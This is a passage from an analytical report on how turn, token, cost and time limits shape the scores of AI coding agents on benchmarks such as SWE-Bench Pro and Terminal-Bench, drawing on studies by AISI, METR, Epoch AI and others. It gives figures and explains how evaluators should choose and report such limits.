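| Gain from the highest published limit to the cap | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Failed runs that hit the cap, with feedback | 1% | 39% |

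All of these token counts include input, output and reasoning.

#### Converting turns into tokens

Published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro limit turns, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens those limits allow. They counted the tokens each of their own runs had used when it reached the published turn limit. They averaged these counts for each model, then took the median across models. By this estimate, a 50-turn limit allows 473,000 tokens and a 250-turn limit allows about 16 million.

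Five times as many turns thus used 34 times as many tokens, which is more than rereading alone would explain. If every turn added the same amount of text, the formula in the first section would give an increase of at most about 25 times, and compaction should have made it smaller, so later turns in these runs probably added more text than early ones.

The cap of 30 million tokens can also be roughly converted to turns. Between turns 51 and 250, the average call used about 78,000 tokens, and compaction kept the history to about 130,000. If each later call used between 78,000 and 130,000 tokens, the extra 14 million would allow another 110 to 180 turns. The experiment therefore extended the highest published limit from 250 turns to perhaps 400.

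These are averages over very different runs. An agent that prints long test logs may use 16 million tokens well before turn 250, while one that reads short extracts may never use that many. The conversion is good enough to mark a region on a graph, but not to predict which runs a particular turn limit would stop.

#### How a run earns credit

McFadyen and colleagues credit a run from the moment it first submits a correct answer, whatever it submits later. At a budget of *t* tokens, the score is

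*S*(*t*) = (runs with a correct submission within *t* tokens) / (all runs).

This curve can't fall because a run never loses credit. Like the completion-only score *S*(*B*) from the second section, it excludes correct code the agent hasn't submitted.

The rule could overstate the ability of an agent that finds a correct answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or last submission. They report that this lowered scores on most benchmarks but made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. The claim about SWE-Bench Pro can hold only for the last submission, because later submissions added 12.7 points without feedback, which implies a rise from about 53% to 66%.

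If the last submission is as good as the best one, that gain does not depend on hidden tests, and a user could get much of it by asking the agent to reconsider its work and accepting the final version. Nine tenths of the gain came by the fourth submission. An ordinary evaluation ends the run at the first submission, so raising the turn limit could not recover these points. The rule about when a run ends affected the score far more here than the last 14 million tokens did.

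### Gains of 25% and of 0.3 points

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post summarising the Institute's work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The June paper reports "little headroom beyond typical budgets" on the same benchmarks, with gains of 0.3 and 1.3 points. Both statements can be true because they describe different parts of the curve of performance against token budget.

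For SWE-Bench Pro, the whole range from 1 million to 10 million tokens lies between the published limits of 50 and 250 turns. For Terminal-Bench, most of that range lies between the shortest and longest time limits. The paper's curves rise a good deal within the limits that evaluators already use and much less beyond them, which is above 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench.

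The post doesn't specify whether the 25% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points, but it is probably relative. The post also reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, up to 5 million tokens. The paper reports an average gain of 11.9 points on that benchmark over a wider range, starting from a budget of only 64,000 tokens. Because the curve can't fall, the gain over part of that range can't be larger than the gain over all of it. The 22% must therefore be relative if both documents describe the same runs.

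Single runs ended at about 67% on SWE-Bench Pro and 66% on Terminal-Bench. A 25% relative gain ending near those scores would be a rise of about 13 points, from around 53% to 66%. This is an estimate, since AISI gives one figure for the gain on both benchmarks, but a 13-point difference is large enough to change how competing models rank.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a limit of 250 turns is already on the flat part of the curve. A limit of 50 turns corresponds to less than half a million tokens, which is below the starting point of the 25% comparison. Scale AI's decision to raise its limit from 50 turns to 250 therefore fits these results. The loss at 50 turns may have been smaller than the curve suggests, because the official harness submits unfinished changes when an agent reaches the limit.

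The baseline for Terminal-Bench is more misleading because it applies the longest time limit, 3.3 hours (7.3 million tokens), to every task. The median limit is only 15 minutes, so the 1.3-point gain understates how much the larger budget improves scores over the benchmark's usual rules. The lower end of the range, about 1 million tokens for a 10-minute limit, is closer to what a typical task allows. The July post seems to use that end when it describes performance as still improving at ten times the usual budget.

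The token budget grew by 88% on SWE-Bench Pro but only 37% on Terminal-Bench, so the Terminal-Bench curve was much steeper at the end. Scores rose at a rate of about 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and 9 points on Terminal-Bench. If the Terminal-Bench rate held, doubling the budget to 20 million tokens would add nearly 3 points.

### Why the runs ended

Much of the plateau on SWE-Bench Pro occurred because few agents were still using the extra tokens, so it is not clear evidence that extra tokens don't help. Most agents had stopped looking for new solutions long before they reached the cap of 30 million tokens. Without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 8% reached the cap. With feedback, 69% ended in success, 31% in repetition and 0.3% at the cap.

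The rule against repetition was also a limit, since an agent that submitted the same patch three times might still have found a better one later. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether submissions were equivalent, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability may vary between benchmarks. The rule seems unlikely to explain the whole plateau, because three equivalent submissions with no work in between are a fairly clear sign that an agent is stuck.

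Faults in the benchmark may explain more. All six models could solve 71 of the 100 tasks in at least two runs, and the newest model could solve only slightly more than the oldest. Because models released ten months apart succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks, some of the remaining tasks may be impossible to solve as written. The later audit mentioned in the first section supports this, since it repaired or retired most of the public tasks. The gain of 0.3 points may therefore depend as much on the old task set as on the models.

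On Terminal-Bench, many runs ended because they reached the cap of 10 million tokens. This happened in 39% of the failed runs with feedback and 34% of all runs without feedback. Some agents without feedback had already submitted a correct answer but kept working because nobody told them that it was correct.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as still rising if, over the last doubling of the budget, it gains at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the doubling. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 runs in each condition, so one or two successes decide whether its curve counts as still rising. The results there are mixed, and the differences between models mean little. On Terminal-Bench, all six models passed the threshold, and the average slope was far above it.

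### One long run against ten short ones

An evaluator can use 30 million tokens on a task in one long run or divide them among ten runs of 3 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two methods using their recorded runs. They counted a task as solved by the short runs if any of the ten submitted a correct answer within its 3 million tokens. The long run also got credit if any of its submissions was correct, so both methods were scored as if a correct submission could always be identified.

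At the full token budget, ten short runs solved 70.1% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 67.3% for one long run. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 72.0% and 65.7%. The short runs did better only near the full budget, starting at 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and somewhere between 5 and 10 million on Terminal-Bench. At smaller budgets, one long run did better.

With a total of 16 million tokens, for instance, each of ten runs on SWE-Bench Pro would have 1.6 million. Many runs would use up their tokens before the agent had understood the code, made a change and tested it, and ten unfinished attempts are no more useful than one. With 30 million tokens, each short run has enough to finish, while the agent in a single long run has often begun to repeat itself. Starting a new run then helps more than adding turns to one that is stuck.

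*Interaction Scaling* (2026) seems to give the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding problems with matched token budgets. With 1,000 tokens, the best of several independent attempts solved 80.0% of the problems, and a single run that revised its code after feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the single run did better, solving 93.3% compared with 77.8% for independent attempts.

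The size of the tasks probably explains the difference. These problems are so short that several complete attempts fit into 1,000 tokens, while a run that depends on feedback has barely begun to use it and doesn't benefit until 5,000. A repair in a large repository takes thousands of times as much text, so ten attempts fit only in a very large budget. In both studies, parallel attempts need enough tokens to finish, and the single run keeps its advantage only while its own results provide new information. The figures from *Interaction Scaling* are rough because they cover only 15 problems, but the gap of 15 points at 5,000 tokens is well outside the variation between its repeats.

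Newer models gained less from parallel attempts in the Institute's experiment. The trend was clear on Terminal-Bench and weak on SWE-Bench Pro. With Claude Opus 4.6, ten short runs solved fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than one long run, even at the full 10 million tokens. If that pattern continues, it will become harder to make up for low limits on individual runs by running an agent several times.

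### How newer models use a larger budget

AISI reports that newer models gain more than older ones from additional tokens, so a fixed budget may understate the progress between them. The evidence is stronger on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-Bench Pro. To find out where the gains come from, McFadyen and colleagues separated changes in how many tasks a model can solve at all, how often it succeeds on those tasks, and how many tokens a success takes.

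From the oldest to the newest of the six models, the share of tasks that a model could solve in at least two runs rose by about 25 points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The success rate on solvable tasks rose by about 15 and 10 points respectively. These are regression estimates for a task of average difficulty.

On the tasks that all the models could solve, however, the same method implies that the newest model needed 39% fewer output tokens than the oldest on Terminal-Bench and 22% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. If the tasks stay the same, a limit can therefore matter less as models improve, because it may no longer stop them before they finish. It matters more when evaluators add harder tasks that only the newer models can solve, and only with long runs.

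AISI notes exceptions to the average results, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Tokens and human task time

Evaluators often describe the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. AISI compared this time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for a success. The software data cover 211 tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. The number of tokens grew with human time according to a power law,

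*T*(*h*) = *c* · *h*^α,

where *h* is the human time, *c* is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With α at 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With α at 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

AISI illustrates the relationship with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These numbers grow faster than the power law predicts. Even with α at 1, a 40-hour task needs 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so it would need a billion only if the one-minute task needed more than 400,000. The fitted exponent is a better guide than the round numbers, though AISI has not yet published the full analysis behind it.

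The data for both long and short tasks may distort the slope. Tasks that needed more tokens than the agents had don't appear as successes, which would make long tasks seem to need fewer tokens than they do. Short tasks probably have more successful runs, so the one that used the fewest tokens may have used unusually few. AISI also describes the variation around the trend as significant.

#### Why a fixed budget removes the longest tasks first

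Given a budget of *B* tokens, the longest task an agent can finish is

*h*max = (*B*/*c*)^(1/α).

Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 2 million tokens. A budget of 16 million then allows tasks of up to 8 hours if α is 1, and up to about 20 hours if α is 0.7. The agent will fail any longer task, however capable it is. The budget begins to matter on much shorter tasks, because the formula gives the fewest tokens a successful run can use, and most runs need more.

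When an agent rereads its whole history each turn, its total token use grows faster than its number of turns. If AISI's counts include that rereading, a task that takes a person four times as long would need up to four times as many tokens but only about twice as many turns. Doubling the turn limit would then increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete by about as much as quadrupling its token budget. Once compaction keeps the history at a constant size, token use grows in proportion to the number of turns.

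#### What this does to time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If the token budget is too small for the longest tasks, the model fails them even if it could have solved them with more tokens, and those failures lower the estimate. The effect is largest for the best models, because weaker ones would have failed the long tasks anyway.

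AISI found that raising the token budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the leading models' estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours and made the recent trend about 60% steeper. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for software repair, where the size of the effect could be quite different.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that bigger tasks take more work for both people and AI systems, so a longer horizon at a higher budget doesn't necessarily mean that extra spending is making up for a lack of ability. Over a certain range, an agent's cost stays at a roughly constant fraction of what a person would cost. Beyond that range, returns level off and each improvement takes more tokens than the last. Extra spending makes up for a lack of ability only in this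 second range.

On this view, giving the same number of tokens to a ten-minute task and a ten-hour task treats them unequally. METR (2026) considers measures that plot an agent's score against its spending and compare that curve with the one for people, using a common unit such as dollars. METR expects agents' curves to flatten sooner than people's on most present tasks. If so, comparisons with people also depend on the budget, and a small budget will tend to favour the agent.

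### Budgets of billions of tokens

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, shows how large these budgets can get. An agent must rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read its documentation and study example tests. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including tests the agent hasn't seen. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software.

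In the original study, agents had up to 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days, according to Epoch AI's description of the scoring. That token limit is more than 300 times the cap that McFadyen and colleagues used for SWE-Bench Pro. The harness summarises earlier history so that runs can continue past the context window, and the agent can check its work against the visible tests as often as it likes. The test results give it new information to act on, whereas the agents that kept resubmitting the same SWE-Bench Pro patches had no feedback.

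Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect, but they don't count as complete solutions because the benchmark requires passing every test.

Many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at 4% of its eventual cost, and an evaluator would have recorded a failure. The run also lasted more than twice as long as the six hours that *ProgramBench* allows for a similar task. One attempt at a larger program cost $2,600 and took 19 days, so even the *MirrorCode* leaderboard would now stop it after little more than a third of that time.

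Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (26 June 2026). The models may have seen some of the original programs during training, since the code is public. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents succeeded on some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. Memorisation may therefore have helped, but it doesn't explain all the results.

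These runs show that some successes are out of reach at ordinary budgets. They don't measure how the score rises between $10 and $251, so an evaluator can't use them to find what lower limit would have been enough. The programs are also unusually well suited to long runs, because the agent can check any behavior of the new program against the original. An agent asked to build something new has no such reference and may run out of useful things to do much sooner.

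## Run lengths and published scores in ordinary evaluations

Most evaluators test each model under a single limit. Their records still show how long the runs were, and a few evaluators have changed a limit and published new scores. This evidence is easy to misread because run length depends on the task and the model as well as the limit, and evaluators who change a limit usually change other settings too.

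### What SWE-agent's developers concluded in 2024

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the harness of that name and argued that larger budgets would probably not help much. They limited each run to $4 and, if a run exceeded that amount, graded the edits it had made so far. GPT-4 Turbo, their best model, solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench, or 12.5%. Its successful runs took a median of 12 turns and cost a median of $1.21, while its unsuccessful runs averaged 21 turns and $2.52. It submitted 93% of its successful patches before reaching the spending limit, compared with 69% of all its patches.

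Comparing a median with a mean exaggerates the difference, because a few expensive runs raise the mean. Successful runs had a mean cost of $1.59, still well below $2.52.

On the full benchmark, those percentages imply that about 711 runs reached the cap and that only 20 or so of them contained a correct patch. The stopped runs therefore held little finished work, but that doesn't show how many tasks the agent would have solved with more money. Of the patches the agent submitted itself, 17% were correct. If the other 691 stopped runs had continued and succeeded at half that rate, the agent would have solved about 58 more tasks, a fifth more than it did.

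A cap also lowers the average cost of recorded successes, because a run that would have succeeded after spending $6 counts as a $4 failure. This probably affected Claude 3 Opus more than GPT-4 Turbo, since Opus's successes cost an average of $2.59.

Even in 2024, some tool designs led agents to use up their budget. One version of the search tool showed matches one at a time, and agents tended to go through all of them, sometimes until they ran out of money or context. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.0% of a 300-task subset with that version, 15.7% with no search tool, and 18.0% with a version that listed all the matches together.

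When Scale AI relaxed its limits, the SWE-Bench Pro scores of 2025 models rose by 16 and 25 points. The doubts about larger budgets don't apply to these models, though they were reasonable for a model that solved an eighth of the tasks.

### Why long runs fail more often

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found the same link between length and failure in *SWE-Master*, where they collected runs by two models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, on four sets of training tasks. On all four, the resolve rate fell as the number of turns rose, and most successes took between 20 and 60 turns. They attribute the decline partly to harder tasks and partly to the clutter that builds up in a long history.

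Task difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose an agent solves 90% of 50 easy tasks, taking 20 turns on each, and 30% of 50 hard tasks, taking 80 turns on each. Its short runs succeed three times as often as its long ones, but stopping the long runs earlier would not improve any of them. A silent limit of 40 turns would remove all 15 successes on the hard tasks and lower the overall score from 60% to 45%.

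Real tasks differ in difficulty at least this much. Zhou and colleagues found that GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model, solved 62% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators expected to take an engineer under 15 minutes, but only 2% of those they expected to take over an hour. The model often used up the whole time limit on tasks it couldn't solve.

To find out whether length itself makes a run less likely to succeed, we have to compare runs on the same task. In the replay study of Qwen3.6-27B, length was a poor predictor of success in such comparisons.

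Faulty tasks add to the number of long failures. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the tasks they changed, 28.8% of the tokens recorded as spent on failed attempts had gone into work that the corrected versions showed to be solvable.

### How training changes run length

Song and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in two stages. They first had it imitate successful runs by the two larger models, leaving out runs of more than 100 turns. As they increased the number of examples to about 60,000, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2% to 57.8%, while its average run fell from roughly 115 turns to 94. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct patches. Its score rose to 61.4%, and its average run grew to 111 turns. Average run length is therefore a poor measure of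 ability, since the model improved both when its runs got shorter and when they got longer.

The reward helps explain why the runs grew. During reinforcement learning, the model had 150 turns and saw a countdown after each one. It received the full reward for submitting a correct patch, and half if it hit the limit with a correct but unsubmitted patch in the repository. Song and colleagues added the half reward because, early in training, about 20% of runs reached a limit, and 24.3% of the runs that ended without a submission had solved the task. Giving those runs no reward had made training unstable.

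After training, the most common run length was 120 to 140 turns, just under the limit. The model ran more commands and made more edits than before, and seems to have learned to spend most of its turns testing and revising. Its longer runs still failed more often than its shorter ones.

Some of the added turns were probably unnecessary. Song and colleagues later gave the model a tool for jumping to the definition or uses of a function and trained it on examples of the tool's use. Its average run fell to 92 turns, and its score barely changed, at 61.0%. They caution that the extra training may account for part of the drop in turns.

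#### Testing at a different limit

Song and colleagues tested the model under limits from 25 to 150 turns, before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions' scores rose substantially as the limit increased, then began to level off beyond 125 turns. The model scored higher after reinforcement learning at every limit.

A lower limit tests how well this model's habits carry over to shorter runs, as well as its ability to repair code. Its average run lasts 111 turns, so a silent limit of 100 would stop many runs during work the model had learned to do. A countdown might help, since the model has learned to work with one, but during reinforcement learning it saw only countdowns from 150. A countdown from 50 would give it a third of the turns it was used to.

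The levelling-off beyond 125 turns is also hard to interpret because no training run could exceed 150 turns, so the model never received a reward for a longer fix. Raising the test limit to 300 would probably change little for this model, but one trained with 300 turns might learn to use them. The curve may therefore understate what the same training method could achieve if runs could be longer during training.

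Two models of similar ability could therefore swap places depending on the limits their developers used in training.

### Long runs by weaker models

Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *SaaSBench*, asked eight models to build complete business web applications, such as booking systems and online shops, from written requirements averaging about 4,400 lines. Each of the 30 tasks allowed 500 turns and three hours. The score is the average share of the points available from automated checks, so an incomplete application can earn partial credit. These are the results in the OpenHands harness:

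| Model | Average turns | Average time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 7 minutes | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 13 minutes | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 102 | 30 minutes | 18.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 159 | 137 minutes | 8.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 218 | 112 minutes | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 223 | 84 minutes | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 258 | 72 minutes | 4.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 279 | 56 minutes | 6.8% |

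MiniMax M2.7 took nearly eight times as many turns as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower. Across the eight models, the correlation between turns and score is −0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small.

Ren and colleagues found that the two models scored similarly for different reasons. GPT-5.4 stopped early, after little testing or debugging of the whole system. MiniMax M2.7 kept debugging and patching without getting much closer to a working application. Both usually stopped well before turn 500, so a higher limit would probably have made little difference to either.

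Ren and colleagues conclude that the quality of each cycle of reasoning, action and feedback matters more than a larger budget. Their results are consistent with this but don't show what a given model would gain from more turns, because every model ran under the same limit. GPT-5.4 might have scored higher if something had made it keep testing. It did score 10.6% in another harness, Claude Code.

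*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that extra turns don't make up for limited ability, but a "turn" in this benchmark is a whole round of maintenance. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. The harness then runs the tests again. A task allows up to 20 of these rounds, so the limit isn't comparable with a limit of 20 model calls.

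Among the 20 models tested, the weaker ones tended to use all their rounds without meeting the remaining requirements, while the stronger ones finished early. The benchmark's design partly explains this pattern, because a task can end early only if the agents complete it. A model that completes more tasks will therefore use fewer rounds on average.

Progress within tasks is better evidence. For every provider's models, most of the improvement came in the first four rounds, probably because the easier requirements came first. However, Chen and colleagues measured improvement by the best result reached so far, which can't fall when an agent breaks something. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test, and 12 of the 20 models broke such tests more often in later rounds. More rounds could therefore make the final code worse while the plotted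 curve stayed level.

### SWE-Bench Pro before and after the change

Scale AI's decision to loosen its caps on SWE-Bench Pro produced before-and-after scores for two models. Deng and Da tested both in SWE-agent on the public tasks:

| Model | 50 turns and $2 | 250 turns, no cost limit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | +25.1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 41.8% | +15.9 |

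GPT-5 led Claude by 8 points under the low caps. Under the higher caps, Claude led by less than a point, which is within the margin of error of about 3.5 points on each score. The change fits Gao and Peng's finding that Claude 4 Sonnet loses more than other models under a tight silent limit.

Chance can't explain gains this large. The benchmark, the harness and the named models were the same, so the looser limits probably account for most of the improvement. But the turn limit and the cost limit changed together, and the scores don't show which one had been stopping the runs. In the first section's example, a run at Claude Sonnet 4's prices without caching would pass $2 on turn 34. If the real runs cost as much, raising only the turn limit would have made no difference.

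The size of GPT-5's gain is less certain than Claude's. In the first results that Scale AI published with 250 turns and no cost limit, GPT-5 scored 36.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%. Scale described those results as initial and subject to change. Claude's score has stayed the same, but GPT-5's later rose by 5.5 points with no announced change in the limits, so its gain from the looser limits could be about 10 to 16 points.

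#### Unsubmitted failures under the low caps

Deng and Da also analysed the failed runs from the 50-turn tests. GPT-5 had not submitted in 73% of its failed runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 had not submitted in 56%. Claude still gained more when the turn caps went up, so the share of failures without a submission didn't predict which model would benefit more.

Their analysis can't show how many of these failures the caps caused. They asked GPT-5 to classify each failure from the last 20 turns of the run. It attributed 96% of GPT-5's unsubmitted failures to tool use, and 91% of Claude's to an overlong context or to being stuck in a loop. No category for unsubmitted runs was simply "reached the limit". A cap might stop an agent that would have kept looping or one that was a few turns from a fix, and the labels don't distinguish the two. The counts also need checking, since the failures listed for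 GPT-4o add up to 789 on a benchmark with 731 public tasks.

#### How mixed limits distort comparisons over time

GPT-5.4 scores 59.1% on Scale Labs' current leaderboard, 33 points above GPT-5's original 25.9%. GPT-5 itself gained 16 of those points when it was rerun with looser caps. The other 17 include the effects of a different harness and a higher reasoning setting as well as a better model.

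The same leaderboard lists GPT-5.2 at 29.9%, 12 points below the older GPT-5. Readers should check whether GPT-5.2's row is in grey type, which marks a 50-turn run, before concluding that the newer model is worse.

In the revised paper, Deng and Da put the higher scores in their main table, but they still describe their method as limiting all models to 50 turns. They also still conclude that the best models solve 23% of the tasks, a result from the capped runs.

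### When several settings change together

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation, with a new harness, new environments for running the tasks and new token limits. It retested key models and reported that their performance improved significantly. Because all three changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the token limits.

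Any of the three changes could have caused the improvement. Epoch AI reports that models almost never reach the new token limits, but we can't tell from this how often they reached the old ones. The changes may also have reinforced each other. For example, a better harness might let an agent make good use of a budget that it would have wasted with the old harness.

Testing the new harness and environments with the old limits would isolate the limits' effect in that set-up. Cutting off the new runs at the old limits wouldn't be enough, because Epoch AI shows agents how many tokens they have left, and they might have worked differently if they had seen a smaller number.

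Scores can change when the tasks change, even if the budget stays the same. Buchanan and colleagues corrected the faulty tasks they found in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. An evaluator who had raised the time limit at the same time might have attributed much of that increase to the extra time.

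For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the developers removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 others and reset the time, processor and memory limits in the same release. They gave it a new major version number to show that earlier results need new runs. The difference between a model's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of the new time limit.

Published scores for the same model also vary between evaluators. *SWE-Master* lists a reported score of 73.8% for GLM-4.7 on SWE-bench Verified in an internal harness, but Song and colleagues measured 66.2% in their own harness. Zhou and colleagues measured 71.2% on 466 of the 500 tasks, using mini-SWE-agent with a limit of 250 turns. Different turn limits may explain some of the nearly 8-point spread, but the harnesses, the tasks and ordinary variation between runs could also contribute.

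### How much the computer matters

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a February 2026 post, measures how far a setting unrelated to turns can move a score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six different resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task's container if it exceeded the benchmark's recommended computing resources even for a moment, while the most generous had no cap.

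| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

The first increase in resources prevented many crashes but had little effect on the score, because most of the agents whose containers had crashed would have failed anyway. Similarly, a turn limit can stop many runs without lowering the score much if few of those runs would have succeeded.

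Between three times the recommended resources and no cap, errors fell by 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. The extra resources let agents use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with the standard library, which takes far less memory. A memory limit therefore favours models that use the second approach, much as a turn limit favours models that submit early.

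The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Nebius measured a similar gain of 1.8 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B when it raised the turn limit from 100 to 500. If two evaluators used different turn limits and different machines, and their SWE-bench scores were 2 points apart, a reader could not tell which difference caused the gap.

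Anthropic advises treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. SWE-Bench Pro's gains of 16 and 25 points are far above that threshold, while most of the changes Nebius measured are below it. The threshold comes mainly from one benchmark and one company's models, so it is a rough guide. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it has not measured the effect.

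### Models too slow to compare

Slow responses matter most when an evaluator limits time, and they can keep a model out of a comparison. Zhou and colleagues left the DeepSeek family out of their comparison of 36 open-weight models because pilot runs were slow and a full evaluation would have exceeded their experimental budget. DeepSeek's absence is therefore no evidence that its models would have scored badly. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a published score of 73.1% on the same benchmark, close to GLM-4.7's.

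Excluding a slow model, instead of letting it time out, leaves readers with no low score or timeout record to show how speed affected the selection. Zhou and colleagues mention the exclusion, but their findings about which models offer the best value apply only to models that ran fast enough on their hardware.

Zhou and colleagues gave each model the fewest processors that could run it reliably, and this hardware strongly affected how long a run took. GLM-4.7 averaged 41.6 minutes per task. A model that took three times as long would average just over the two-hour time limit and would exceed it on many tasks, whatever its turn limit. With more processors, the same model might finish well within the time limit.

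A time limit can also make a generous turn limit irrelevant for some models. In the web application tests by Ren and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 took about 52 seconds per turn and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 9. At those rates, three hours would allow Kimi roughly 210 turns, so it would run out of time before reaching the official limit of 500. Gemini could take all 500 in about 77 minutes.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 reduces this problem by allowing eight hours for every task, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still occasionally did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its running times varied widely. So a time limit that hardly affects most leading models can still lower the score of a model that works for longer.

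Missing runs can skew the choice of tasks as well as the choice of models. Zhou and colleagues needed complete records from both GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.7 to simulate handing tasks from a small model to a large one, and they had both records for 466 of the 500 tasks. The missing records cover 2% of the easy tasks, 9% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. The savings they report therefore come from a set of tasks slightly easier than the full benchmark, and starting with a small model saves the most on easier tasks.

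## How to choose, report and standardise a turn limit

Readers usually can't find out what turn limit was used for a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study and found no turn limit in 57 of them. Some of those benchmarks are sets of questions that a model answers without tools, so a turn limit would mean little there. But limits are also usually missing for SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. Only two of the 20 sources the study lists for it give a turn limit, and both come from Scale AI. The other 18 include model announcements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

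### What evaluators recommend

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators plot scores over a range of budgets, describe the rules of each run, and justify those rules by the purpose of the test. They also recommend comparing generations of models under the same rules over the same wide range of budgets. A small fixed budget can hide progress between generations.

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets". It raises the budget until further increases no longer let a model solve harder tasks. That test may be too lenient for a benchmark score, because a larger budget could still raise the model's success rate on a task it already solves sometimes, for example from two runs in five to four in five.

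AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends that evaluators publish their limits on turns, tokens, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from one whose budget was too small. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on cybersecurity tasks. AISI leaves open whether the same is true of software engineering, and notes that METR's results suggest it may not be true of all such tasks.

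METR's advice has changed over time. In an example protocol for testing whether models could act dangerously on their own, METR (2024) set the computing budget at at least twice the cost of the human labour a task would need. For a task that takes an engineer an hour at $100, the budget would be at least $200, twenty times the $10 at the top of the usual range for software benchmarks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a more empirical method, in which METR runs each task six times under token and time limits, then checks whether the model had enough tokens.

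In July 2026, METR surveyed ways to turn a curve of score against budget into a single number and declined to recommend one. An evaluator can report the score at a fixed cost, the score where the curve levels off, or the cost of reaching a fixed score. The score at a fixed cost is adequate if spending more barely changes it. If the curve never levels off, there is no levelling-off score to report, and if a model never reaches the fixed score, there is no cost of reaching it.

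In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks through a shared evaluation system. They focus on cost, and ask leaderboards to publish dollar costs and token counts beside accuracy and to analyse the logs systematically. On one web-browsing benchmark, two agents scored within two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

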